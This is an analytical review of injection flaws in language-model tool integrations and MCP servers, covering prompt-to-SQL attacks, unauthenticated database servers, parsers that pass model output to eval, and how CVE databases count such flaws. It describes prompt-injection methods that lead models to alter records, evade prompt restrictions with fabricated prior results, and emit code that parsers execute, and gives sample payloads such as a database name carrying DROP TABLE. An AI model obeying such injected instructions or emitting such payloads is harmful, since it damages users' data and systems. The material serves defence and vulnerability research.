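Research on language models and SQL injection is older than MCP. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, trace it to work by Perez and Ribeiro, who showed that a simple instruction could override a model's original ones, and by Greshake and colleagues, who hid instructions in data that the model would retrieve. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, then studied what such instructions could do to a database.

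Researchers used LangChain, a library for connecting models to other software, to build a chatbot for a fictional job-listings website. The model turned each question into an SQL query, LangChain ran the query, and the model phrased the results as an answer. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table.

With LangChain's standard prompt, an attacker didn't need to know any SQL. A request in ordinary English to change John Doe's telephone number produced a correct `UPDATE` statement, which LangChain ran. Pedro and colleagues named this prompt-to-SQL injection. Its results resemble those of ordinary SQL injection, but the model writes the whole query, so there is no developer-written query for the input to break out of. Parameterised queries don't help because there is no fixed structure to protect. The statement is valid SQL, but the person who asked for it had no right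 to make the change.

The researchers next used the prompt to tell the model to refuse any operation that changed data. It refused a plain request to delete the users table, but complied when the attacker included a made-up record showing that the same request had already succeeded. They also told the model to return only the current user's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for rows that belonged to both users, which returned nothing. The restriction failed when the attacker then claimed to be user 2.

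An attacker could also plant instructions in the database by posting a job advertisement. One advertisement made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs. Another made it change a victim's email address and then answer the victim's question without mentioning the change. Changing the address could let the attacker take over the account.

Pedro and colleagues ran each attack 30 times on GPT-3.5. Every attempt succeeded, except that the false "no jobs" answer worked in only 60 per cent of attempts on a chatbot that could make several queries. They repeated the attacks on six other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and reproduced most of them, though not the email change on GPT-4.

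These models are now old, and the success rates are weak evidence about current ones. Later work also suggests that the choice of model matters. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested server-side request forgery, another old flaw, on seven models and found that susceptibility varied substantially. They argue that a model usually gives an attacker a way to reach an existing weakness instead of creating a new one.

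Pedro and colleagues proposed four defences:

- restricting the database account's permissions
- rewriting each query before it runs
- having a second model check for attacks
- placing the user's data in the prompt in advance, so that the model has less need to query the database

Database permissions are the most dependable of these defenses, because the database enforces them whatever the model writes. Query rewriting can limit a query to the current user's rows, but the code has to handle every form of query the model might produce. An attacker may be able to deceive the second model as well as the first. Preloading suits small amounts of data better than a large database.

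### Akamai's review of official servers

MCP has made chatbots like the job-listings one easy to set up, since many servers offer a tool that accepts SQL. Akamai researchers used an automated tool with AI support to review about 300 official MCP servers. They examined how each server identified callers, what it allowed them to do and how it issued commands to the systems behind it. They reported vulnerabilities in the servers for three database products: Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS.

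Akamai describes the three as representative samples of a wider problem, but does not give a full count of its findings or estimate how many flaws its tool missed. The three therefore do not show that one per cent of official servers are vulnerable.

**Apache Doris** is a database for analysing large amounts of data quickly. Its MCP server had more protection than most. It verified each user's identity, assigned a clearance level and checked every query before running it. The `exec_query` function accepted SQL by design, so the server relied on the query check to keep callers within their permissions.

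The function also took an argument called `db_name`, which named the database to use. The server never checked this argument, and it placed the value in front of the query. A second fault made the first worse, because the validator examined only the first portion of the resulting text. This sketch shows the principle, though it is not Doris's code:

```python
def exec_query(sql, db_name):
    full = "USE " + db_name + "; " + sql
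    validate(first_statement(full))
    database.run(full)
```

If `db_name` is `sales; DROP TABLE orders`, the first statement is the harmless `USE sales`. The validator approves it, and the database then runs the rest, including the command that deletes the `orders` table. Even a perfect list of forbidden statements would not have caught this, because the validator did not examine all the text that the database received.

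A placeholder would probably not have solved the problem, since the argument names a database. The server could instead have compared the name with the databases the caller was allowed to use. Checking the complete text would have been a second defence, and a read-only account would have prevented the deletion even if both checks failed.

Akamai reported the flaw to Apache on 27 November 2025, and Apache patched it on 30 December. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66335 Detail* (2026), versions before 0.6.1 are vulnerable.

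Kirs (2026), in *CVE-2025-66336*, announced a second SQL injection vulnerability in the same server. A different part of the code, which looks up the database's structure, also pasted a database name into a query and ran the query without the caller's permissions attached. Upgrading to version 0.6.1 fixes this flaw too.

**Apache Pinot.** Pinot is a database for analysing live data. The main problem with its MCP server, which StarTree develops, was that anyone who could reach the server over the network could use it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-410* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-49257, attributes this to default settings under which the server accepted connections from other machines, required no login, and carried out requests with its own database credentials. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

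Akamai also describes an SQL injection in this server, which checked only that a query began with `SELECT`. The attack did not depend on this weak check. An unauthenticated user could read data with an ordinary `SELECT` query, which the tool was built to run, and could change table settings through other tools that did not take SQL. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-49257* (2026) accordingly classifies the flaw as CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function.

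Akamai and OSV list different versions as vulnerable. Akamai lists version 1.1.0 and earlier, because StarTree added a login option in October 2025, two weeks after Akamai made contact. But StarTree left the option off by default, and the OSV advisory lists every version up to 3.0.1. The advisory's range is the safer guide, since it is backed by quoted settings from the later code. Version 3.1.0, released on 25 May 2026, accepts connections only from the same machine by default, and accepts remote connections only if the operator turns on logins. It also replaces the `SELECT` check with a parser that allows a single read-only statement. The advisory credits an independent researcher, not Akamai, with the report that led to it.

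**Alibaba RDS** is a managed database service. One component of its MCP server offered a single tool, which searched stored descriptions of database tables. Like the Pinot server, this component listened for connections from other machines and did not authenticate them. A stranger could retrieve table names and structures, which are useful for planning a further attack, but the tool did not run SQL. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-9680* (2026) lists the cause as CWE-1188, an insecure default.

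Alibaba decided in November 2025 not to fix the problem, and Akamai took the case to the CERT Coordination Center. Alibaba did publish a CVE record for it in July 2026. GCVE (2026) lists versions 1.8.0 to 3.1.2 as affected, while Akamai lists all versions.

These servers needed different fixes. Requiring a login would not repair the Doris validator, because a user with low clearance could still exploit it. The Pinot server needed a login requirement, because even with perfect query checks, a stranger could still have used its other tools.

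### Who can attack, and what they gain

The scores below use CVSS version 3.

| Flaw | Weakness | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ios-simulator-mcp, CVE-2025-52573 | Command injection (CWE-78) | A way to place a value in a tool call, such as planted text that a model copies | Commands on the developer's Mac | 6.0 |
| mcp-remote, CVE-2025-6514 | Command injection (CWE-78) | Control of a server that the user connects to, or of an unencrypted connection | Commands on a Windows machine | 9.6 |
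| Apache Doris, CVE-2025-66335 | SQL injection (CWE-89) | Access to the query tool | SQL that the validator should have blocked | 5.3 |
| Apache Doris, CVE-2025-66336 | SQL injection (CWE-89) | Access to a tool that looks up database structure | Information about databases outside the permitted one | 8.1 |
| Apache Pinot, CVE-2026-49257 | Missing authentication (CWE-306) | A network connection to the server | Data and settings within reach of the server's account | 10.0 |
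| Alibaba RDS, CVE-2026-9680 | Insecure default (CWE-1188) | A network connection to the server | Table names and structures | 5.8 |

The two command injections share a CWE number because both let a shell interpret outside text. For mcp-remote, OSV's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) describes an attack that is easy to carry out over the network and requires no privileges, although the user has to connect to the server. The attack on ios-simulator-mcp is less predictable if it depends on a model's cooperation. Still, the scores do not show which flaw is riskier for a particular developer. Someone who connects only to a trusted server over an encrypted connection has little to fear from the mcp-remote flaw, but may be exposed to the ios-simulator-mcp flaw by asking a model to read strangers' bug reports every day.

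The Doris scores are harder to explain. OSV's *CVE-2025-66335* (2026) gives 5.3 to the flaw that, according to Akamai, lets an attacker run arbitrary commands on the database. The scorer recorded only a slight loss of confidentiality and no harm to the data. That fits an account with very limited access, but not one that can delete tables. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66336* (2026) gives 8.1 to the second flaw, whose description mentions only access to metadata. An operator should treat both flaws as serious unless the server's database account is tightly restricted.

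Scores for SQL injection can vary just as much within one record. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11529* (2026) describes an injection through a resource address in a MySQL server. It rates the flaw 6.3 under CVSS version 3 but 2.1 under version 4. The record classifies the flaw as CWE-74, the broader category for injection, so a search for CWE-89 would miss it.

Missing authentication can also make an injection much easier to exploit. Koi's *Command Injection Flaw in Framelink Figma MCP Server* describes a server for the design program Figma with both faults, listed as CVE-2025-53967. The server listened on an open port without authentication, so an attacker on the same network could send the hostile argument directly. If the server had accepted calls only from the user's own application, the attacker would have had to get a model to send the same argument.

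## Case reports of parsers that run model output as code

A parser turns the model's text into a tool name, arguments or a more complex object. Some parsers do this by running the text as code, so an attack can succeed before a tool handler receives the call and can check its arguments.

### How a conversion becomes an execution

The `read_note` call is written in JSON, which requires double quotation marks. Models sometimes write Python notation instead, with single quotation marks, which a JSON parser rejects. Python offers two easy ways to accept it. The function `ast.literal_eval` reads only literals, which are written-out values such as numbers, strings and lists. `eval` runs the text as a Python expression.

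| Text from the model | `json.loads` | `ast.literal_eval` | `eval` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"path": "tuesday.txt"}` | Returns the argument | Returns the argument | Returns the argument |
| `{'path': 'tuesday.txt'}` | Error | Returns the argument | Returns the argument |
| `open("tuesday.txt").read()` | Error | Error | Opens the file and returns its contents |

A developer who tests only with ordinary arguments will see no difference between the last two functions. But an expression can also start other programs, so anyone who controls the text given to `eval` can usually take over the process. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* calls this mistake eval injection (CWE-95), a variant of code injection. A related function, `exec`, runs whole programs.

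Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) is a less direct route. Programs often serialise an object, writing it out as text or bytes, and later deserialise it to rebuild the object. An object's class determines what code runs when the program creates the object. If the saved text names the class and the program accepts any name, whoever wrote the text can choose which code runs. An attacker only needs to pick something harmful from the code already installed.

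### LangChain's calculation chains

Early chatbots were poor at arithmetic but could often write a correct program for a calculation. LangChain, the library behind the job-listings chatbot, therefore offered ready-made sequences of steps, called chains, that sent a question to a model, ran the Python code that came back and returned the result. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), one of these chains, LLMMathChain, let an attacker use prompt injection to run any code through `exec` in every LangChain version up to 0.0.131. The flaw scored 9.8 under CVSS version 3.

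The attacker did not have to get past a quotation mark or semicolon, because the model's answer was the entire program. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, illustrates the risk with a mathematics website of the same design, where an attacker could word a problem so that the model wrote code to encrypt a connected database.

PALChain, which had models write short programs to solve word problems, also used `exec`. Two CVEs describe code execution through PALChain, so a count of CVEs would include what is essentially one mistake twice. GitHub's *langchain arbitrary code execution vulnerability* (2023) gives 0.0.247 as the first version that fixes CVE-2023-36258, while Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting langchain package, versions [,0.0.236)* (2023) gives 0.0.236. GitHub's *langchain Code Injection vulnerability* (2023) gives 0.0.236 as the fix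 for the other, CVE-2023-36095.

Both chains ran generated code by design, but a developer who added a calculator to a website did not mean to let visitors run programs on the server. A calculator only needs to parse arithmetic, but PALChain handles word problems, which may need variables and loops, so its code has to run in a sandbox.

### LLMSmith's search of frameworks and applications

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern beyond LangChain's calculators. RCE stands for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's machine. They used a tool called LLMSmith to search the source code of 11 Python frameworks for building applications that use language models.

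LLMSmith worked backwards from dangerous functions such as `exec` and `eval`. For each one, it found the files that mentioned it, identified the functions in those files that called it, and then traced the callers of those functions until it reached one that application developers use directly. In LangChain, one call chain led from `exec` back to `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, which lets a model answer questions about a table of data.

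This method is fast because it does not follow data through the program. A call chain shows that one function can lead to another, but not that an attacker's text can reach the second function, so the researchers checked each chain by hand. LLMSmith found 51 chains, and 44 of them could lead to arbitrary code execution. In some of the others, an attacker could not control the input to the dangerous function. Auto-GPT was safe from the attack because it ran generated code in a separate container.

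The researchers counted 20 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every framework except Auto-GPT. Developers confirmed 17, and the findings led to 13 CVE numbers. Three LangChain functions with the same fault count as three vulnerabilities but share one CVE. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 with a prompt. The other three required a malicious file or a direct request, and two of them were in Langflow, a visual tool for building model applications.

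PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables of data, blocked certain keywords and functions in model-generated code, but the researchers reached forbidden functions indirectly through Python's own features. They also bypassed a fix in LlamaIndex, another framework, through a third-party library that the fix still allowed. A list of forbidden names is a weak defense because Python code can reach the same function in many ways.

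The researchers then tested 51 web applications. They found 24 by searching public source code for six of the vulnerable functions, and chose the other 27 from descriptions in app directories and on social networks, mostly without being able to see their code. Because a chatbot can invent a plausible result without running any code, LLMSmith first prompted each application for answers that a model could not easily guess, such as the hash of a random string (a long number computed from it). It then tried harmless system commands, followed by attempts to contact an outside machine and take control of the server.

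Seventeen of the applications were exploitable, 16 through code execution and one through SQL injection. In 14, the researchers could gain lasting control of the server. Seven of the 16 code execution attacks worked with a plain request. Another seven required prompts that overcame the model's instructions or safeguards, and two had to bypass restrictions on the code.

Liu and colleagues picked applications that seemed likely to be vulnerable, so the result of 17 in 51 is not a prevalence estimate. The total also includes 13 applications that did not work properly and 10 that could not run code. Of the 20 that passed the test for running code, 16 were open to code execution. Access to source code also made a large difference. The attacks succeeded on 14 of the 24 applications found through public code, but on only three of the other 27. Part of that gap reflects how the researchers chose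 the applications, since many of the 27 could not run code at all.

The researchers could identify a deliberate protection that stopped the attack in only two applications. Both ran the generated code in the visitor's browser, so an attacker could not use it to reach the server.

### Tool-call parsers in vLLM and Xinference

vLLM, a program that runs models on a server and answers requests over the network, used `eval` in one of its tool-call parsers. Unlike the calculation chains, which were supposed to run code, a tool-call parser only needs to read the arguments.

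Different model families write tool calls in different formats, so vLLM has a separate parser for each. Miggo's *CVE-2025-9141* traces the flaw to the step in the Qwen3-Coder parser that converts each argument to its proper type. In simplified form, it worked like this:

```python
def convert(value, declared_type):
    if declared_type in STANDARD_TYPES:
        return convert_standard(value, declared_type)
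    try:
        return json.loads(value)
    except ValueError:
        return eval(value)
```

The last line was a fallback for values that the parser could not otherwise understand. According to GitHub's *vLLM has remote code execution vulnerability in the tool call parser* (2025), an attack required three settings or conditions:

- the operator had turned on automatic tool calling
- the operator had selected the `qwen3_coder` parser
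- the tool's definition gave the argument no recognised type

The attacker also needed an account on the server and had to get the model to write the code as an argument. Someone with an account could easily meet the third condition by leaving the type out of the tool definitions, which requests to vLLM normally include. An outsider who planted text in a document would have needed the application's developer to have left the type out.

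The flaw affected versions from 0.10.0 up to but not including 0.10.1.1. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* reports that vLLM's developers added the parser in July 2025 and released a patch on 20 August, the day the flaw became public. This was more than two years after the first LangChain record. The flaw scored 8.8, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates it important rather than critical because the attacker needs valid login credentials.

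A year later, researchers found the same mistake, without that protection, in Xinference, another program for serving models. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-61539* (2026) reproduces the official record, which gives the flaw the maximum score of 10. Xinference passed tool calls from Llama 3 models to `eval`, and Hatagale (2026), in *CVE-2026-61539*, notes that the default installation required no login. Anyone who could reach the server could send a prompt with a tool definition, even for a tool that did nothing, and try to make the model answer with a Python expression.

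The code in Xinference did contain what looks like a precaution:

```python
eval(model_output, {}, {})
```

The expression can still run system commands even though the two dictionaries that specify which names it may use are empty, because Python automatically adds its built-in functions, including one that loads other modules.

Version 2.7.0 fixes the flaw. Hatagale reports that the patch replaced `eval` with functions that treat input only as data. Operators who cannot upgrade can block strangers from the chat interface or stop running Llama 3 models through the affected Transformers backend. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-61539* (2026) listed no exploitation as of 24 August 2026, only three days after publication.

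In both programs, the attack works only if the model repeats the attacker's expression accurately. This is easier to achieve by sending prompts directly than by planting text for the model to read, because an attacker who sends prompts can see the replies and try again. Asking the user to approve each tool call would not prevent the attack, because the server runs the expression while it is still parsing the call.

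Anyone searching vulnerability databases for this mistake needs to check several CWE numbers. GitHub lists the vLLM flaw as unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502), the Xinference flaw is recorded as eval injection (CWE-95), and INCIBE lists the LLMMathChain flaw under the broad category of injection (CWE-74).

### LangChain's marker for saved objects

The LangChain flaw of December 2025, CVE-2025-68664, is a true case of unsafe deserialisation. LangChain's functions `dumps` and `dumpd` serialise data, and `load` and `loads` rebuild it. To distinguish its own saved objects from ordinary data, LangChain marks them with the key `lc`. For example, this object stands for a secret that LangChain should look up in the server's environment variables, where operators often keep passwords and access keys:

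```json
{"lc": 1, "type": "secret", "id": ["EXAMPLE_KEY"]}
```

`dumps` should have escaped any `lc` key in ordinary data by labelling it as plain data, but it did not. According to GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), `load` then treated the attacker's data as a genuine LangChain object. With the old default settings, it replaced the object above with the secret itself.

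According to the advisory, the most common route was through fields in a model's response, such as `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`. An attacker could influence these fields through prompt injection, and LangChain would later save and reload them. A developer could be exposed without calling `load`, because some of LangChain's functions for streaming responses and storing message history called it internally. For instance, version 1 of the streaming function `astream_events` was vulnerable, but version 2 was not.

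An attacker could not create objects of arbitrary classes, because LangChain already allowed only classes from three of its own packages. Loading a secret put it only in the application's memory, so the attacker still needed a way to see it, such as a reply that included it or a permitted class that sent data over the network when instantiated.

These limits make the severity debatable. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives a score of 9.3. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* describes the result as arbitrary code execution, which goes further than LangChain's own advisory, which describes stolen secrets and the side effects of creating permitted objects. The advisory also warns that Jinja2 templates can run Python code, and the patch blocks them by default. Red Hat's reading is therefore plausible for some applications, but the advisory doesn't support it for all of them.

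Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of the `langchain-core` package fix the escaping. They also stop `load` from reading secrets from the environment by default and restrict it to a list of approved classes. These restrictions matter because an application might load data that `dumps` never processed, such as a file from an untrusted source.

### What safer parsing can and cannot decide

Restricted literal parsing is the most complete of these repairs because a function that reads only data cannot run expressions. Very large or deeply nested input may still crash the parser, but that is far less serious than an attacker taking control of the system.

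A schema helps by defining the expected type of each argument. In vLLM, an argument declared as a standard type never reached `eval`. The protection failed when the type was missing or unrecognized, because the parser guessed instead of returning an error. A safe parser has to reject whatever the schema does not cover, even though some legitimate calls will fail.

During deserialisation, a type allow-list limits the classes that text from outside the program can name. The protection this gives depends on how short the list is and what the classes on it do. LangChain's earlier restriction to three packages was a kind of allow-list, but it admitted classes that could open files or contact other machines. The patch introduced a narrower approved list.

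None of these measures can detect whether anyone wanted the call. Suppose the model calls `read_note` with the path `salaries.txt`. The call is well formed and passes the handler's own check, because the file is in the notes folder. But the user asked about Tuesday's meeting, and the request for the salaries may have come from a document that the model read while answering. Ananto and colleagues also showed that a parser can treat text that a model merely repeats as a tool call.

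An application can catch such a call by keeping its own record of what the user asked for and where each argument came from, or by asking the user to confirm the call. An operator can also keep the salary data out of the folder.

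## What vulnerability databases record

Each case report covers only a few flaws, while vulnerability databases hold hundreds of thousands of records. A flaw gets a record only if someone finds it, reports it and persuades someone else that it is a flaw. The totals therefore depend on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws exist, so the databases are an imperfect guide to which flaws are most common in tool integrations and how severe they are.

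### From a flaw to a numbered record

A hobby project may never have had an outsider review it for flaws. People who find a flaw usually report it privately to the maintainer, but some never do, including those who mean to exploit it. If the maintainer has abandoned the project, the report may go unanswered. The finder can still request a CVE number, but may decide that a record for a little-used program isn't worth the trouble. Companies that run hosted services often fix their own flaws without publishing anything, because their customers have no software to upgrade.

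An organisation called a CVE Numbering Authority then decides whether the report describes a vulnerability and, if so, assigns the number. Many software companies do this for their own products, and Forkast reports that Anthropic recently became one of them. GitHub can assign numbers for open-source projects on its site. A vendor that regards the reported behaviour as intended may not assign a number. Cyata's first report on Anthropic's Git server nearly went unrecorded in a similar way.

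Even when a CVE exists, a flaw can be hard to distinguish from a feature. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35028* (2025) describes a command injection in the HexStrike AI MCP server, in a component named `EnhancedCommandExecutor` that is evidently meant to run commands. According to the record, the component is vulnerable because an argument that begins with a semicolon can start a command of the attacker's choosing, typically with administrator rights.

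A maintainer can publish a GitHub advisory in the project's own repository, with or without a CVE number. GitHub keeps a central database, but its staff review advisories only for packages from registries it supports, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Some users run MCP servers straight from the source code, and a flaw in a server that was never published as a package can easily go unreviewed.

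Finally, someone chooses a CWE label and a CVSS score. The numbering authority may supply both, and analysts at the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) may add their own. The NVD has had a backlog of records awaiting analysis since early 2024. Choosing a label also involves judgement. For example, the parsers that passed model output to `eval` contained similar mistakes but received different CWE numbers.

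### How 146 candidates became 63

Sun and colleagues collected known flaws to test VIPER-MCP, their system for finding flaws in MCP servers. They searched the NVD and GitHub's advisories for terms such as "MCP", "Model Context Protocol", "mcp server" and "modelcontextprotocol", and found 146 candidate CVEs from 2025 and 2026. They then read the advisories and inspected the affected code.

The researchers removed records that did not concern MCP servers, such as flaws in client libraries, development tools and software development kits, which are packages of ready-made code for building servers and clients. They also removed records of servers written in languages that VIPER-MCP could not analyse. This left 63 of the 146 records, or 43 per cent. The researchers rebuilt the server in each remaining record at its vulnerable version and ran it.

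Some of the 83 discarded records described real vulnerabilities. These rules would exclude the severe command injection in mcp-remote because mcp-remote is client software. They would also exclude a flaw in a server written in Go because VIPER-MCP handles only Python, TypeScript and JavaScript, which the team estimates cover 83.7 per cent of the MCP ecosystem.

A keyword search for MCP also misses relevant records that don't mention it. It would probably miss the `eval` call in vLLM's tool-call parser, which affects model applications whether or not they use MCP. Sixty-three is a reasonable size for a test set of known server flaws, but the search was too narrow to count all recorded flaws in tool integrations.

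### Why a rising count can measure search effort

The same team then ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 public repositories and found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers by the time the paper appeared. That is more than the 63 CVEs reported by others that remained after filtering. Issuing the new numbers did not make the servers less safe, because the faulty code was already public.

The other 39 flaws had no CVE number yet, and some of the assignments were still pending. Weak evidence does not explain the gap, because the researchers had demonstrated a working attack for all 106 flaws. A database search at the time would have missed more than a third of the flaws that this one team already knew about.

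The same thing happened with machine-learning software a few years earlier. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues count 194 AI-related CVEs in 2020 and 539 in 2021. They call the jump artificial and attribute it to Google's audit of its machine-learning library, TensorFlow. They expect another rise in 2026, partly because Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, added a category for AI infrastructure in 2025. In their experience, vulnerability reports about a type of product usually surge once it enters the contest.

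Organised searches for vulnerabilities are also getting larger. Forkast attributes 126 CVEs published in the first half of 2026 to a single Anthropic programme, Project Glasswing, but it is unclear how many of them concern MCP.

Some of the growth must still be real, because MCP did not exist before November 2024 and the thousands of servers written since then contain new mistakes. Yearly CVE totals can't separate the two causes. To do that, researchers would have to search comparable samples of servers in the same way at different dates.

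### How many MCP CVEs are there?

Published totals differ widely, mainly because they cover different things. For 2025, Girnus and colleagues give 95 CVEs in MCP servers. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, from Helmet, which sells security software for MCP, summarises an analysis by Arve Kjoelen, a former security chief at McAfee, of 99 MCP-related CVEs from the same year. Noqta's *MCP Security* gives roughly 15 for 2025. *MCP Servers Are the New Attack Surface* (2026) describes a dedicated MCP vulnerability database with 50 entries in April 2026. The security company Securin reports 6,802.

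| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noqta | 2025 | CVEs reported in the MCP ecosystem | About 15 |
| *MCP Servers Are the New Attack Surface* | Up to April 2026 | Entries in an MCP vulnerability database | 50 |
| Sun and colleagues | 2025 and 2026 | CVEs in MCP servers, after filtering | 63 |
| Girnus and colleagues | 2025 | CVEs classified as concerning MCP servers | 95 |
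| Kjoelen, as summarised by Helmet | 2025 | MCP-related CVEs | 99 |
| Sun and colleagues | 2025 and 2026 | Keyword matches, before filtering | 146 |
| Securin | Any year | CVEs in anything present on the scanned servers | 6,802 |

Securin's total is so high because it includes flaws in the other software on each server. The most common one, CVE-2022-0563, was present on 350 servers. It is in a set of basic Linux utilities and dates from 2022, before MCP existed. Operators have good reason to know about such flaws, but they can't be used to judge the quality of tool handlers.

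The totals of 95 and 99 agree fairly well, which makes Noqta's 15 look like a serious undercount. But the classification behind the 95 is imperfect. Girnus and colleagues selected AI-related records with a keyword filter and then had a language model check them, but they do not list the keywords. Their MCP category contains 102 CVEs for 2018 to 2025, with 95 from 2025 and none from 2024. If those figures are right, the other seven predate MCP, so the method must have included some unrelated products.

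Lists that give CVE numbers can contain errors too. OX Security, a software security company, lists CVE-2026-33224 for two products, Bisheng and Jaaz, so counting products gives a different total from counting CVE numbers.

### Which weaknesses appear most often

Command injection is the most common type of vulnerability in the records for MCP servers. Girnus and colleagues report that command and code injection (CWE-77, CWE-78 and CWE-94) make up more than 60 per cent of MCP vulnerabilities. CWE-78 is a subcategory of CWE-77. According to Helmet's summary, Kjoelen attributed roughly 60 per cent of his 99 CVEs to command injection, mainly under CWE-77 and CWE-78.

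These percentages are not fully independent, because both analyses use CVEs from the same year and probably share most of them. The first is also based on limited data, since only 664 of the 6,086 AI-related CVEs in the Trend Micro study had a CWE label in the company's database. The report does not give the number of those 664 that were for MCP servers. Most public CVE records have a label, so the company's copy was probably incomplete.

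Sun and colleagues' results suggest that path traversal is more common than the public records imply. Their table lists 66 entries: 34 command injections, 23 path traversals, eight SSRF flaws and one that combines SSRF with path traversal. That is about two path traversals for every three command injections. VIPER-MCP searches for only these three types, so the table cannot contain any SQL injection and its percentages are not comparable with those from a general database, but the ratio of path traversals to command injections is still informative. A person looking for a dramatic demonstration may prefer command injection, while an automated search gives both types a more equal chance of being found.

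AI software in general has a more varied mix of vulnerabilities. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which an attacker gets a script to run in another user's browser, is the most common type, at 9.3 per cent of the 664 labelled CVEs. Code injection accounts for 6.8 per cent, unsafe deserialisation for 5.7 per cent and path traversal for 3 per cent.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of GitHub advisories for packages related to language models, also found that familiar weaknesses were the most common. Among 99 different CWE numbers, code injection appeared 24 times, and command injection (CWE-77) and unsafe deserialisation appeared 22 times each. The study found no implementation weakness specific to language models and concluded that the pattern matched that of conventional software.

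*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares software built around language models with conventional software, using a dataset that covers 2023 to 2025. The two had a similar mix of weaknesses, especially for path traversal, web request handling and resource exhaustion. Among vulnerabilities in which the model itself plays a part, four injection types (CWE-74, CWE-77, CWE-89 and CWE-94) made up 65.9 per cent.

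Adding a model to a product does not seem to change the product's flaws much, but flaws that involve the model's output are concentrated in code that runs text. This is partly because of how the groups are defined. A web interface with a cross-site scripting flaw belongs to the wider group even if the model is not involved in the attack, whereas a function that runs model output as code nearly always qualifies for the narrower one. The 65.9 per cent therefore describes a group of vulnerabilities, not the chance that a given tool has an injection flaw.

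### Why severity comparisons are weak

Nearly half of the scored AI-related CVEs in the Trend Micro study were rated high or critical. Of the 6,086 records, 3,257 had a CVSS version 3 score. Of these, 11.1 per cent were critical (9.0 or above) and 37.9 per cent were high (7.0 to 8.9). Including the 2,829 unscored records in the total lowers the combined share from 48.9 to 26.2 per cent. At one point, the study incorrectly gives 26.2 per cent as the share of scored CVEs.

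For MCP servers, Girnus and colleagues give a high or critical share of 38.2 per cent. That is 39 of the 102 CVEs in the category, so the calculation appears to include unscored records. The share should therefore be compared with 26.2 per cent, which makes MCP flaws look more severe than average, rather than with 48.9 per cent, which makes them look less severe. Even the fairer comparison could mislead, because a category with a larger proportion of scored records will have a higher share of severe ones without containing worse flaws.

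If analysts score urgent cases first, the scored records will look more severe than the rest, and the average severity could fall as the backlog shrinks, without any change in the software. Some records also lack a score under version 4 of CVSS, the newer version. The HexStrike AI record, from November 2025, has a version 3 score of 9.1, but INCIBE still listed its version 4 score as pending after an update in April 2026. Comparing that record with one that has only a version 4 score mixes two scales, which can give very different scores, as they did for the flaws in Anthropic's Git server.

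How researchers find flaws affects the scores too. The Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's programme for buying vulnerability reports from outside researchers, received 35 AI-related submissions. Eight (23 per cent) were critical, about twice the rate among scored AI CVEs. Researchers who hope to sell a report have reason to look for serious flaws, so a database that relies on such reports will list a higher share of them than one filled by routine code review.

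Helmet reports that Kjoelen found MCP vulnerabilities more severe than those in AI software overall and in non-AI software. This may well be true, since command injection usually gets high severity scores and makes up much of the MCP total. But Helmet's summary gives no score distribution, and Helmet is not a neutral source because it sells MCP security products.

None of these studies soundly compares the severity of vulnerabilities in tool integrations with those in general software over the same period. The closest comparison is of CVE counts, which rose in 2025 by 34.6 per cent for AI-related CVEs and 17.9 per cent for all CVEs. A sound comparison of severity would need programs of similar age, purpose and popularity, a similar amount of searching for vulnerabilities in each, and one scorer using one version of CVSS.

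### Thirty CVEs in 60 days

In the spring of 2026, many articles claimed that researchers had filed 30 MCP CVEs in 60 days and that 43 per cent of them were shell injections. The claim appears to come from *The Fourth Layer* (kai_security_ai, 2026), a blog post of 24 February. The post cites Kai's own count of 30 CVEs, from an analysis published three weeks earlier. Another essay describes Kai as running autonomously on a rented server, so an AI agent apparently made the original count.

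The February post updates the count to 33 and divides the CVEs into groups, but the groups add up to only 32. Ten are in servers that pass unsafe input to a shell through `exec`, and three are in servers that use Python's `eval`. The total of 13 is 43 per cent of the original 30, which is probably where the percentage comes from, though the post does not give the calculation. If so, "shell injection" is the wrong name for the whole group, because an `eval` flaw is code injection. Shell injection alone would be a third of the 30.

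The time span is also uncertain. The post refers to "33 CVEs in six weeks", but the earlier figure of 30 was a running total from the beginning of February. By 9 March, *MCP Security 2026* (2026) was reporting this as more than 30 CVEs filed in January and February. The article's most striking example is a flaw in mcp-remote, a package with more than 437,000 downloads. The flaw scored 9.6, but the article's own timeline places it in July 2025.

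That article divides the total into 43 per cent exec or shell injection, 20 per cent flaws in clients and other tooling, 13 per cent authentication bypass, 10 per cent path traversal and 14 per cent other. AI Agent Digest's *30 CVEs in 60 Days* also gives 43 per cent for injection, but 13 per cent for path traversal. Neither lists the 30 CVEs, so readers can't check which path traversal figure is right. On 30 April, AgentLair (2026) repeated the first article's percentages as a breakdown of all 2026 filings. It is very unlikely that every share stayed the same after two more months of new CVEs.

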